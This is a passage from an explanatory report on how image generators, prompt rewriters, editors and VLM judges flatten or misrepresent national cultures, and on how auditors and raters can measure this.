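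Swiss and Nordic pairings had the highest scores. Finland with Swedish prompts scored 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5, and all three Swiss pairings scored above 0.48 in every system. Only 15 to 22% of the vocabulary for these pairings was distinctive, but the top words appeared for 77 to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. For China, Ukraine and Romania, the systems used more distinctive words but used them mostly for prompts where they were relevant.

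These results don't fit a simple division between the West and the rest of the world. Some Arabic-speaking countries had high markedness but only moderate flattening, while Switzerland had moderate markedness and the most flattening. A country's tourist image may matter as much as its distance from the West. Of the benchmark's 31 pairings, 17 are European, one is from sub-Saharan Africa and none is from Southeast Asia, so a country outside the benchmark could show more flattening than Switzerland.

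Equal scores also do not mean equal harm, because the score measures repetition, not whether the repeated image is insulting. Finland does have snow for part of the year, and the Swiss raters in the study by Kiden and colleagues did not find their country's clichés demeaning.

### What the choice of mean does to the flattening score

The arithmetic mean that Urman and colleagues use doesn't penalise an imbalance between prevalence and spread, although they say it does. Values of 0.18 and 0.92 give 0.55, the same as two values of 0.55. A geometric mean, the square root of the product, does penalise imbalance and gives √(0.18 × 0.92) ≈ 0.41 for the first pair.

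The table compares the two means for this case and two invented ones.

| Vocabulary | Prevalence | Spread | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few words used almost everywhere | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| More words used fairly widely | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Many words used where they fit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Using the geometric mean moves the first case from first place to last. The ranges for the Swiss and Nordic pairings would then give scores of about 0.34 to 0.46, instead of 0.46 to 0.59, so those pairings could lose their place at the top. The researchers checked that the ranking stays similar with other cut-offs for distinctive words, but all those checks used the original mean.

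However, the geometric mean is a poor fix because it does not rank the first row highest, and that row is the clearest case of flattening. The underlying problem is prevalence, because a large distinctive vocabulary raises the score under either mean, even if it comes from a varied and accurate account of a country. Reporting prevalence and spread separately avoids this problem, and spread measures flattening more directly.

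### The words behind the scores

The most distinctive words were often clichés, and many appeared in all three systems. For Finland they included "snow", "pine" and "birch", even in prompts about advertising or politics. Switzerland had "alps", "chalet" and "fondue", Egypt had "pyramid" and "desert", and Saudi Arabia had "desert", "palm" and "thobe", a long robe. For Mexico, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 both produced images of sombreros and mariachi musicians.

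The lists also contain misattributions that the scores don't detect. Imagen 4's distinctive words for Switzerland include "lederhosen" and "dirndl", which are mainly Bavarian and Austrian dress. The flattening score counts them as distinctive Swiss vocabulary, so someone who knows the country still has to read the list.

The counting is also uneven across countries. The researchers excluded names of cities and landmarks, such as "eiffel", "kremlin" and "matterhorn", because they considered them labels for a place, but they kept "pyramid" and "sphinx". A revision that put the Eiffel Tower behind every French dentist would add less to the score than one that put a pyramid behind every Egyptian dentist. A fairer version would exclude the country's name and count every landmark.

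Software that reduces words to their basic form can also make them hard to recognize. "Opus" is among the distinctive words for Australia in all three systems, almost certainly because the software read the "Opera" in "Sydney Opera House" as the Latin plural of "opus".

### Testing the original and revised prompts on the same image model

The clichés in the revised prompts often matched those in the pictures. In the three commercial systems, an average of 33 to 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. This overlap doesn't show that the revisions caused the clichés in the pictures, since the image model might have added them even with the original prompts.

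To test whether the revisions had a causal effect, Urman and colleagues gave the original and revised prompts to two open models that don't revise prompts, FLUX.2-dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They used GPT-Image-1.5's revisions for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English. A VLM described the pictures, and any bias it has should affect the results for both versions of a prompt similarly.

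The table shows how often some of the words appeared in the descriptions. A dash means the paper reports no significant change for that model.

| Country and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "jack" (from Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| UK: "decker" (from double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia: "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
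| United States: "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% | – | – |
| India: "kurta" (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% | – | – |
| India: "unpaved" | – | – | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Since the image model was the same in both columns, the revised prompts must have caused most of these differences. British flags were more than three times as common in FLUX.2's pictures with the revised prompts.

In the pictures of India, the two stages added different clichés. The image models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and prompt revision added marigolds, auto rickshaws and the Taj Mahal. Correcting only one stage would leave the stereotypes added by the other. Revision also removed unpaved ground from SDXL's Indian pictures, so in that case it may have replaced signs of poverty with festive clichés.

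### How far the causal evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest for the United Kingdom and Australia, where few people would expect this problem. Of the 26 increases in the table of significant changes, which covers both models, 11 are for the United Kingdom, 11 for Australia, three for the United States and one for India. The table counts "union" and "jack" separately, although they come from the same flag. The United Kingdom also accounts for about 80% of the total increase in average flattening across the four countries on FLUX.2, and about half on SDXL. The experiment therefore shows that revision can cause stereotyped pictures, but it gives little direct evidence about the heavily marked countries of the Middle East and North Africa.

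The flattening scores in this experiment are also on a different scale. Britain's score on FLUX.2 rose from 0.85 to 1.29, but the mean of two shares can't exceed 1. The researchers probably added prevalence and spread instead of averaging them, so these scores aren't comparable with the 0.55 for Finland.

Markedness rose after revision for all four countries on FLUX.2 and significantly for all but India on SDXL. This is weaker evidence than the word counts because the researchers seem to have compared both sets of pictures with pictures from unrevised prompts that named no country. Any detail that revision added, cultural or not, would then increase the distance. On FLUX.2 the median increase was largest for the United States (0.084), although revision hardly changed its flattening score. The researchers also generated pictures from revised prompts without a country, which would have been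 a better baseline for the revised pictures.

Their smaller test on Switzerland, which compared prompt languages, also included revised versions of the English prompts to see whether the effect extends beyond English-speaking countries. The revisions added words such as "fondue", "lederhosen" and "watchtower". The revised pictures were far from the baseline, with a median distance of 0.78 on SDXL and 0.69 on FLUX.2. But the test didn't include a revision that names no country, so these distances don't show how much of the change was cultural.

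This method is also limited because it uses open models in place of the commercial ones. GPT-Image-1.5's image model may respond to its revised prompts more or less strongly than FLUX.2 does. Tests with SDXL may understate the effect because its text encoders normally process only 77 tokens, which could cut off the end of a long revised prompt. Testers who use SDXL should check how many of their prompts exceed 77 tokens.

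### Using revision to reduce stereotypes

Revising prompts should be able to remove clichés as well as add them. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) tested this on pictures from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stability AI, using 100 prompts about places, occupations and personal qualities. GPT-4o scored the pictures for stereotypes using a fixed set of criteria, and was about 88% accurate when checked manually. Rewriting the prompts lowered the average stereotype score by about 61%.

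The figure covers more than culture, so it may overstate or understate the effect on pictures of particular countries. User interviews also showed that the refined prompts could make pictures less relevant or less suited to their context. For example, a rewriter that removes everything typical of Egypt could produce an office that might be anywhere. Testers should therefore measure whether people from the country still recognise it in the revised picture, as well as how many clichés disappeared.

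### What an outside auditor can see in current systems

Urman and colleagues could do this work because all three systems returned their revised prompts, but that access is shrinking. OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to *Images*, its reference page for developers who call an image model directly. The same page describes the revised prompt field as "Not returned by GPT image models". It is therefore unclear whether a model called directly uses the prompt unchanged or revises it without returning the revision.

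OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes another route, in which a language model such as GPT-6 Astra calls the image model as a tool. On this route, as OpenAI explains in its documentation for the tool, the language model revises the prompt automatically and the system returns the revised text. An auditor can combine the two routes:

1. Send the original prompt through the language model, and save both the picture and the revised prompt.
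2. Send the original prompt directly to the same image model.
3. Send the revised prompt directly to that image model.

A difference between the pictures from the last two steps shows what revision contributes. A difference between the pictures from the first and last steps would suggest that the returned text doesn't account for everything the system did. This test uses the commercial image model itself, so it doesn't need SDXL or FLUX.2 as a substitute. Its weakness is that the direct route may also revise prompts without showing the changes. Each comparison also needs several images from each step.

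Google used to allow an even simpler comparison, because its page *Use prompt rewriter* describes a setting that turns prompt revision off. Urman and colleagues found no way to control revision in Imagen 4, but they may have used a different version of Google's service. According to the same page, the system returned the rewritten prompt only when the original had fewer than 30 words, so an auditor who used prompts of 30 words or more would not have seen the rewritten versions.

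That opportunity has probably gone. Google announced in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that all Imagen models would shut down as early as 17 August 2026. The basic examples in its guide to the replacement models, *Nano Banana image generation*, return text and pictures but no revised prompt. The boundary between the stages may also be less clear in these models. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* describes a "Thinking" process in Gemini 3 Pro Image that refines the composition before the model draws the picture, so a cliché could enter at that point without a separate rewriter.

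Urman and colleagues had also planned to audit xAI's system, but from about March 2026 it returned an empty field for the revised prompt. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, updated in November 2026, doesn't mention prompt revision.

| System and route | Does the auditor get the revised prompt? | Can the auditor bypass revision? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, retired in May 2026 | Yes, during the audit | No |
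| OpenAI's GPT Image models through a language model | Yes | Possibly, by calling the image model directly |
| OpenAI's GPT Image models called directly | No | Unclear whether any revision takes place |
| Imagen 4, due to shut down from August 2026 | Yes, for prompts under 30 words | Yes, with a setting |
| Google's Gemini image models | Not in the basic examples | No separate setting in the basic examples |
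| xAI's image model | No, the field was empty in 2026 | Not mentioned in the overview |

These routes are for developers, and the same company's consumer app may revise prompts differently. An auditor should record the route, the date and the version of every model involved, including the language model.

When a system doesn't disclose its revised prompts, an auditor can test it as a whole but can't tell which stage introduced an error. Trying more detailed prompts gives some evidence about the cause. If pyramids appear for "a dentist in Cairo" but not when the prompt also specifies a windowless room, modern equipment and a white coat, the system was filling in details the user had left out. Either a hidden prompt revision or the image model could have added the pyramids.

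## Testing what survives repeated editing and description

The tests described so far evaluate a single output, but a picture often passes through several systems. Someone may generate a wedding picture, edit it three times and post it online, where a VLM captions it and another user turns the caption into a prompt. Each step can drop a cultural detail or replace it with a more common one.

Small losses compound over repeated steps. If each step keeps 90% of the cultural details, a single-step test shows 90% retention, but only 59% (0.9⁵) of the details remain after five steps. Errors also carry over, because once an edit has turned a Yoruba head tie into a plain scarf, the later steps start from an image of a plain scarf.

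### Counting details through a chain

A tester can measure this loss with a checklist:

1. Choose a photograph and ask people from the culture to list and verify the details that a faithful version should keep.
2. Fix a chain of edits or descriptions, none of which asks for a change to those details.
3. After each step, have people who know the culture mark each detail as kept, replaced or missing.
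4. Run the same chain on a picture from a well-documented culture, with a checklist of the same length.

Suppose the photograph shows a Yoruba wedding in Nigeria. The ten details are the bride's gele (a folded head tie), her coral beads, the handwoven aso oke cloth, the groom's wide robe, his soft cap, a talking drum, kola nuts, jollof rice, the guests' matching fabric and the banknotes they press onto the dancers. The control is an American wedding with its own ten details, including the veil and the tiered cake. The results in the table are invented.

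| Step | Yoruba: kept | Replaced | Missing | American: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1. Edit: change the light to evening | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Edit: add an empty table | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3. A VLM describes the picture | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4. A generator draws the description | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 5. Edit: widen the view | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The Yoruba picture lost seven details and the American picture lost three. The chain would probably have lost three of the seven anyway, so the estimated cultural loss is four details. The largest drop came when the VLM described the picture, so a developer should start with that step.

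The tester should also note what replaced each lost detail. Replacing aso oke with Ghanaian kente is a misattribution, while replacing it with plain cotton is a loss of detail. Sometimes a generator adds a gele that the description didn't mention, because it draws one at every Yoruba wedding. The tester should count these geles separately from details that survived the chain.

One pair of pictures can illustrate the method, but a real test needs dozens per culture, because details in the same picture often disappear together, for example when an edit crops out the musicians. The tester also has to check that the editor carried out the instructions, since an editor that ignored them all would keep every detail. *ACEdit* (2026), a study of general image editing, scores the requested edits separately for this reason.

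It also points out that released tests chain only three to five edits, too few for gradual damage to build up. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) uses 100 sessions of ten edits and records how many sessions have suffered lasting visual damage after each edit. A cultural test should record this too, because raters can't judge the cloth in a ruined picture. Chains of descriptions may change most at the start. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), consecutive pictures were generally quite similar from the second round onwards, so scoring only the last step wouldn't show when the loss happened.

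### Five rounds of the same edit

*Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested cultural loss during editing with five families of open models. The tests covered China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, with eight categories from architecture to wildlife and 36 subcategories, such as house, dessert, and bride and groom. The prompts asked for traditional or modern versions or left the period open. Before any editing, pictures from prompts that named no country most resembled those for the United States, the same default other studies found.

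The researchers then used three protocols: repeated editing, adding attributes one at a time, and restyling a picture from one country to another. In repeated editing, they gave the editor the same instruction five times, such as to make the picture represent a traditional house in Kenya. Seventeen expert raters, two for India and three for each of the other countries, judged only pictures of their own country. They saw the original beside the results of the first, third and fifth edits, and rated image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5. The human score is the average of the two ratings.

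An extended version of *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) gives the changes for each editor and country. The table averages these changes but shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 separately because its results differ so much from the rest.

| Country | Human score, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Human score, other four editors | CLIPScore, all five editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −2.4% | −62.5% | −0.4% |
| India | +0.9% | −25.5% | +0.5% |
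| Kenya | −1.2% | −21.4% | +0.4% |
| Korea | +2.3% | −59.5% | +0.6% |
| Nigeria | −10.4% | −66.7% | +1.6% |
| United States | −7.9% | −65.8% | +1.0% |

CLIPScore, which compares a picture with its prompt, changed little while the human score fell sharply. The contrast was greatest for Qwen-Image-Edit's pictures of Nigeria, whose CLIPScore rose by 5.1%, the largest gain in the study, while their human score fell by 66.1% to 1.14. Since no rating can be below 1, the cultural rating can't have averaged more than 1.28. The raters therefore marked down the cultural content as well as the image quality.

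But they may have done so because the pictures were badly damaged. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), a general test of repeated editing, found that Qwen-Image-Edit's pictures became over-exposed and streaky within three edits, even when the edits succeeded. In the study by Seo and colleagues, one conventional metric, the Aesthetic Score, did reflect the damage. This automatic estimate of visual appeal fell from between 4.0 and 4.4 to about 3.0, and its correlation with the human score was 0.78. The finding that conventional metrics stay flat or improve therefore applies mainly to CLIPScore.

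The United States is the closest to a control, and its pictures lost about as much as Nigeria's, while Kenya's lost far less. The study is good evidence that repeated editing with these models ruins pictures, including their cultural content, but it doesn't show that less documented cultures lose more. Each country also had its own two or three raters, so some of the differences between countries may come from how strict the raters were.

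Stable Diffusion 3.5 looks like the safest editor, but it may have kept its score because it changed the pictures least. In the extended version, the table and recommendations favour Stable Diffusion 3.5, but another passage describes FLUX.1 as the most robust.

Seo and colleagues also built an automatic cultural score, for which a language model writes yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia articles and a VLM answers them about the picture. Like the human ratings, the score fell from step to step. It matched the raters' choice of the best of the four pictures 73.8% of the time and their choice of the worst 83.7% of the time. These rates need a baseline, because if the raters nearly always chose the original as best and the fifth edit as worst, a rule that always made those two choices would also match them.

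### Adding details and changing the country

For the second protocol, the researchers started with a green mannequin on a white background. They asked the editor to add, in order, a view of a country's capital, a sign with the capital's name in the official language, a typical food, modern clothing and traditional accessories. Image quality declined as the edits accumulated. The signs often contained gibberish, and the accessories were rated lowest for quality. FLUX.1 Kontext produced the best-looking pictures, while Qwen-Image-Edit followed the instructions for food and clothing more closely.

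The accessories were always edited last, so their low ratings may be due to the four earlier edits rather than any difficulty with accessories. Varying the order between mannequins would distinguish the two explanations.

In the restyling protocol, the editor received a finished scene and a single instruction to transform it into, for example, the Nigerian style. The two editors examined kept the layout and poses but often left clothes, buildings and signs unchanged or made them worse. Qwen-Image-Edit often changed the palette or added national symbols instead. The editors also tended to turn scenes into drawings or paintings for other countries, but kept them photographic for the United States. Every instruction included the word "style", which may encourage painted images, so the word can't explain that difference.

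Seo and colleagues also count it as a weakness that people in the images often kept their original skin tone and features when the target was an African or Asian country. This criticism is harder to accept, because the protocol was meant to preserve the subject's identity. The restyling results also describe examples without giving counts. For each scene, a tester could list the clothes, buildings and signs that ought to change and count how many did.

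### What a description keeps of an object

Descriptions lose details for a different reason: the writer has to choose what to mention. *Polytropos* measures this loss by turning descriptions back into pictures. Five VLMs described 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and an OpenAI image generator drew each object from the text alone. GPT-4.1-mini then separately named the culture of the new picture and that of the original photograph.

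It named the recorded culture for 52.1% of the photographs and for 54.6% to 59.1% of the new pictures, depending on which VLM wrote the description. Gains and losses partly cancelled out. With GPT-4.1-mini's own descriptions, the culture was recognisable only in the new picture for 13.6% of objects and only in the photograph for 6.7%.

A higher score therefore doesn't mean the description was faithful. The paper attributes the higher scores to new pictures that show a typical object of the culture instead of the particular one. In its examples, a figure seen from behind became one facing the viewer, yellow lettering became gold, and naturally patterned stone became an ink painting on stone. The descriptions kept the cultural setting in each case. The examples come from seven selected cases, so they don't show how common such changes are.

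*Polytropos* also checked whether GPT-4.1-mini could identify the exact object. The model reported an identification for 0.49% of the new pictures and 2.67% of the photographs. Because it recognised so few objects even from the photographs, this check can't show how much detail the descriptions lost. A checklist for each object would be more sensitive.

The study's best control is a set of 230 object descriptions written by the museums. After the same process, the recorded culture was no longer recognisable for 11.7% of these objects and newly recognisable for 10.9%. For the VLMs' descriptions of the same objects, losses ranged from 9.1% to 11.7% and gains from 10.9% to 15.2%. The VLMs' descriptions therefore lost the recorded culture no more often than the museums' did, and the largest difference in gains was only ten objects.

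The VLMs received catalogue records as well as photographs, and the records named the culture for 328 of the 750 objects from which the sample came. Some descriptions may therefore contain a label that the VLM didn't get from the picture. The VLMs were also instructed to select meaningful features rather than describe everything, so part of the loss in these results was intended. To test what a VLM sees, a tester should supply only the picture and ask for a full description. Deleting the names of cultures from the description before generating the new picture would show whether the visual details alone convey the culture.

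### Whether a picture's culture reaches a story

Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, studied a freer kind of description by having five open VLMs write 73,500 children's stories for 42 nationalities. Each prompt combined a picture from the internet with a request, such as a story about kindness for a Canadian child. The stories contained many cultural words, including "jollof" for Nigeria and "pierogi" for Poland.

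In a sample of 250 stories, the models' average ratings out of ten ranged from 6.50 to 8.86 for using the picture, but from 3.42 to 6.28 for cultural authenticity and from 2.04 to 5.10 for cultural nuance. The scores are averages of ratings given by two people and Claude Sonnet 4. The two people were chosen for their knowledge of several cultures, but they can't have had an insider's knowledge of all 42 countries.

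The prompt is a bigger problem because it names the nationality, so a model that ignored the picture could still put jollof into a story for a Nigerian child. A tester could leave the nationality out, or keep it and use a picture of a Polish kitchen, then count the items from the picture that appear in the story.

### Separating cultural loss from general loss

Converting an image to text and back loses visual detail, whatever the subject. For *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) generated 150 pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe them, and generated new pictures from the descriptions. The difference between the original and new pictures crossed the threshold for substantial loss in 99.3% of pairs on a measure of perceptual difference and in 91.5% on a measure of structure.

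These figures overstate what the descriptions lost. Both measures compare pictures region by region, so a new picture with all the same objects in different places scores badly. Two pictures generated from the same prompt would also differ, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

It doesn't score culture either, although one of its examples shows a cultural loss. The prompt asked for a "nuragic shrine", a building of Bronze Age Sardinia. The description kept the round stone walls and the bull horns but dropped the name of the culture, calling the building an "ancient stone rotunda or temple".

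Longer chains can remove almost all of the original content. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each between an image generator and a VLM. The pictures converged on 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. A loop this long would probably erase an American wedding as well as a Yoruba one.

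For this reason, a claim of cultural loss needs a control, which means running the same chain on objects from well-documented cultures. The control objects should be of the same type as the object being tested, because some types survive better than others. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of similar loops, pictures in loops that began with a toilet stayed more similar from round to round than those in loops that began with an elephant or a fire hydrant. Yet from the tenth round on, toilets appeared in fewer than 40% of the pictures, so using a checklist is safer than relying on overall similarity.

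A test needs more than one control culture, because some cultures are lost in description more often than others. Recalculating the results in *Polytropos* gives the share of objects recognised from the photograph whose culture was lost after description, which was 27% for Europe, 18% for the Americas, 15% for the ancient Mediterranean and 2% for East Asia. A tester who used only European objects as the control would conclude that descriptions preserve other cultures unusually well, and using only East Asian objects would lead to the opposite conclusion.

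As another control, the tester can list ten ordinary details from the original picture that are similar in size to the ten cultural ones, such as a blue chair or the number of guests in the front row. If the gele disappears no more often than the chair, the loss is probably general. If the chair survives and the gele becomes a scarf, the picture's quality can't fully explain the change.

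## Scoring the results with automatic judges and with people from the culture

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a Korean bride in hanbok, the traditional Korean dress, and it draws something closer to a Japanese kimono. A Korean rater would probably notice at once. An automatic scorer will detect the error only if it has learned to tell the two garments apart, and its training images may be much the same as the generator's.

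| Method | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Compares the embeddings of the picture and the prompt | Almost none | Overlooks details |
| VLM as judge | A VLM scores the picture by following written instructions | Seconds of computing per picture | Misses errors about cultures the VLM knows poorly |
| Retrieval-supported scoring | A program finds an encyclopedia article about the object, and a model uses it to score the picture | A large index of pictures and articles | Finds the wrong article, or accepts a faulty picture of the right object |
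| Human raters | People from the culture score or discuss the picture | Wages and recruitment | Too few raters, or raters from only one part of the culture |

### What CLIPScore can and cannot detect

CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and a text, multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(picture, text), 0)

*CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the measure for literal picture captions and reported that it correlated well with human ratings of them. The paper also warned that the score reflects the biases of CLIP's training data.

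Cultural errors are often in the details. Bhalerao and colleagues point out that CLIPScore can be high when the right objects appear in the wrong arrangement, and that it is largely insensitive to word order and negation. A picture of guests wearing shoes could therefore score about as well for the prompt "guests without shoes" as a correct picture.

Rege and colleagues describe a problem specific to culture. CLIP can connect an item with a region only if its training data included enough examples of the two together, and CLIP was also used to help train many popular generators. If a garment was rare in that data, the generator may draw it wrongly and CLIPScore may miss the error.

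The score is more useful for coarse choices. In the language tests by Holtermann and colleagues, it usually matched people's judgments of which of two cultures a picture resembled. But in the editing tests of *Exposing Blindspots*, its correlation with human quality scores was only 0.42.

### How local raters and automatic scores compare in CulturalFrames

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CulturalFrames*, compared several automatic scores with the judgements of people in ten countries. They started with statements about customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, covering family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. GPT-4o turned the statements into short prompts, and three people from each country voted on whether each prompt described something they would see there. After the vote, 983 prompts remained.

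Four generators each produced one picture per prompt. Google's Imagen 3 safety filters blocked 290 prompts, mostly because they involved children, leaving 3,637 pictures. Three local people rated each picture 1 for a complete match with the prompt, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for a poor one. For any rating below 1, they also recorded whether the fault concerned something the prompt stated or something it only implied. In "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the couple is stated, while the sacred fire and the priest are implied.

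Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. The paper reports that models missed stated expectations 68% of the time and implied ones 49% of the time, but these are percentages of the ratings below full marks. Across all ratings, models missed stated expectations in about 30%, implied ones in about 22%, and both in about 8%.

Even the 44% is not a rate of cultural failure, because it includes partial matches and some complaints that had little to do with culture, such as a German rater's remark that two friends in a café weren't visibly hugging. Other complaints were clearly cultural. A prompt about visitors removing their shoes at a Hindu temple produced people with their shoes on, and one about Chinese New Year dumplings produced *baozi* (filled buns). Raters in Japan and Iran complained mostly about implied elements, while those in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil complained mostly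 about stated ones.

The researchers generated four pictures for each of 20 prompts known to produce cultural faults, and the same fault appeared in at least three of the four pictures for every prompt. This consistency makes the use of only one picture per prompt less of a concern.

The automatic scores matched the human raters poorly. UnifiedReward, an open VLM trained on human preferences, did best on prompt alignment, with a rank correlation of 0.31. VIEScore, which asks GPT-4o for a score and a reason, reached 0.30, and CLIPScore did consistently worse. The raters didn't agree much with each other either, with a correlation of only 0.38. An automatic score could exceed 0.38, because it can capture what the raters have in common without any one person's quirks. If it did this perfectly, its correlation with individual ratings could in principle reach about √0.38 ≈ 0.62.

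VIEScore's reasons were worse than its scores. Four language models rated how well the reasons agreed with the human raters' explanations, giving an average of 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the instructions written for the human raters raised this average only to 2.37 and the correlation to 0.32. Training made a larger difference. UnifiedReward's correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the VLM its developers built it from, although the extra training didn't target culture.

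### Judges that favour a position or avoid low scores

Some errors of VLM judges have nothing to do with cultural knowledge. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) gave VLMs three or four CulturalFrames pictures for each of 300 prompts and asked them to choose the best. Seo then looked up how people had rated the chosen pictures. The VLMs had not seen these ratings.

| Who chose the picture | Average human rating of the chosen picture |
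|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 0.77 |
| Highest similarity in CLIP | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.83 |
| Best picture available | 0.93 |

The smaller VLM chose the first picture 49% of the time, when an even spread would have given 28%. Reordering the pictures changed its choice for 60% of prompts. For a Chilean family lunch with *pastel de choclo*, a corn pie, it always chose the first picture, so the human rating of its choice was 0, 0.50 or 0.83 depending on the order. The larger VLM had almost no preference for the first position, but reordering still changed its choice for 43% of prompts.

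Testers can reduce this problem by showing the pictures in several orders and taking the most frequent choice. This raised the smaller VLM's average rating to about 0.80, the same as CLIP's. CLIP can do well here and poorly in CulturalFrames because choosing between pictures made from one prompt is easier than giving scores that are comparable across 983 prompts.

Choosing the pictures that most closely match the prompt can also favour clichés. Pictures chosen by CLIP and by the smaller VLM drew stereotype complaints more often than randomly chosen ones, by 2.6 and 2.3 percentage points. The increase disappeared with a smaller version of CLIP and wasn't detectable with the larger VLM, so the effect isn't general.

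Automatic judges can also be too lenient. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had six recent VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate 626 generated pictures of American and Chinese food, clothes and buildings from 1 to 5. The models gave a 1 or 2 in only 6 to 16% of cases. Of the 213 pictures that American raters scored 2 or lower, the models scored just 10 to 24% that low. A judge that rarely gives low scores will understate how badly a generator does, even if it ranks the pictures correctly.

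### Why a judge can make the worst-known culture look best

The main problem with automatic judges is that they detect the fewest errors for the cultures they have learned least about, which are often the cultures the generator draws worst.

Suppose a generator draws 100 American wedding suits and 100 hanboks, and gets 40 of each wrong. The judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct pictures in both groups. It detects 90% of the faulty suits but only 25% of the faulty hanboks.

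| | American suits | Hanboks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty pictures | 40 | 40 |
| Faulty pictures the judge rejects | 36 | 10 |
| Correct pictures the judge rejects | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 61% | 87% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The generator is equally bad at both, but the judge's report would suggest that it is much better at Korean clothing.

If people from each culture label a sample of the pictures, the tester can estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates and correct its result:

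true error rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the hanboks, this gives (0.13 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.40, the correct error rate. The correction needs a separate sample for each culture, because the judge's detection rate for suits can't be used to estimate its rate for hanboks. Each sample also needs to be fairly large. If the judge detected 5 of 20 faulty hanboks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%, and the corrected error rate from 19% to 100%.

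*VULCA-Bench* reports that VLMs confuse Persian and Mughal miniatures, which differ clearly in style. A VLM judge that confuses them would accept a Persian miniature when the prompt asked for a Mughal one. Better vision would not solve the whole problem, because *NormViz* (2026) found that VLMs often misjudged whether behaviour was culturally appropriate even when given a description of it in words.

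Automatic judges also tend to miss subtler errors. *JuICE* (2026) tested language models as judges of text, using about 7,500 errors that native speakers and models had marked in long answers. The judges often caught plainly factual mistakes but overlooked wrong connotations, missing context and details that didn't belong together. Giving them a list of error types with examples helped.

Adding a second model as a judge is a weak safeguard, since it may have the same weakness as the first. Seo also tested a smaller VLM that, like the 4-billion-parameter one, favoured pictures in early positions. When the two models chose the same picture, people rated it lower on average than a randomly chosen one. Measuring an improvement with an automatic judge carries the same risk. Nayak and colleagues had a language model add cultural detail to 200 prompts and report that the pictures' VIEScore rose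 from 7.3 to 8.4, but no people rated the new pictures.

Automatic judges do much better when they can compare an answer with a reference. In *Pothen*, a language model checked answers about museum objects against the museum's records. It agreed with the final human labels 89% of the time, about as often as the human annotators had agreed with each other before settling their differences. It only had to decide whether two descriptions were compatible, which requires much less cultural knowledge than identifying the object.

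### CAIRE: looking the object up before judging it

Retrieval-supported scoring tries to provide such a reference automatically. Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025), in *CAIRE*, built a system that rates how relevant a picture is to any cultures the user lists, which can be countries, religions, cities or ethnic groups. It works in four steps:

1. It computes an embedding of the picture and finds the 20 closest entries in BabelNet, a multilingual knowledge base with six million entries.
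2. It compares the picture with the names of those entries and keeps the best match.
3. It retrieves the Wikipedia article for that entry.
4. It gives a model the article, with or without the picture, and asks for a separate relevance rating from 1 to 5 for each culture on the list.

For a picture of azulejos, a kind of painted tile, CAIRE should find the entry for them and read about their history. Because it rates each country separately, it can then give both Portugal and Spain a high rating, whereas some tests accept only one country for a shared tradition.

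The researchers validated CAIRE in two ways. They first collected photographs of 68 rare items and counted a rating above 3 as "relevant". The best VLM without retrieval had an F1 score of 41.0, and the best version of CAIRE scored 68.9, a gain of 28 points. That version used a text-only model for the last step, so it used the picture only to find the article. When the same VLM was tested with and without retrieval, the gain was 24.5 points.

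This is a large improvement, but the test favored CAIRE. GPT-4o proposed the items and their cultures, and the researchers checked them against existing Wikipedia articles, so the test excluded items without an article, for which CAIRE would have nothing to retrieve. CAIRE found the exact entry for 86% of the items, and most of the misses were items missing from the knowledge base.

In the other validation, people from ten countries rated how relevant 400 pictures of common subjects, such as breakfasts and weddings, were to their own country. CAIRE's ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with theirs for generated pictures and 0.66 for natural ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one set of ratings that the other accounts for:

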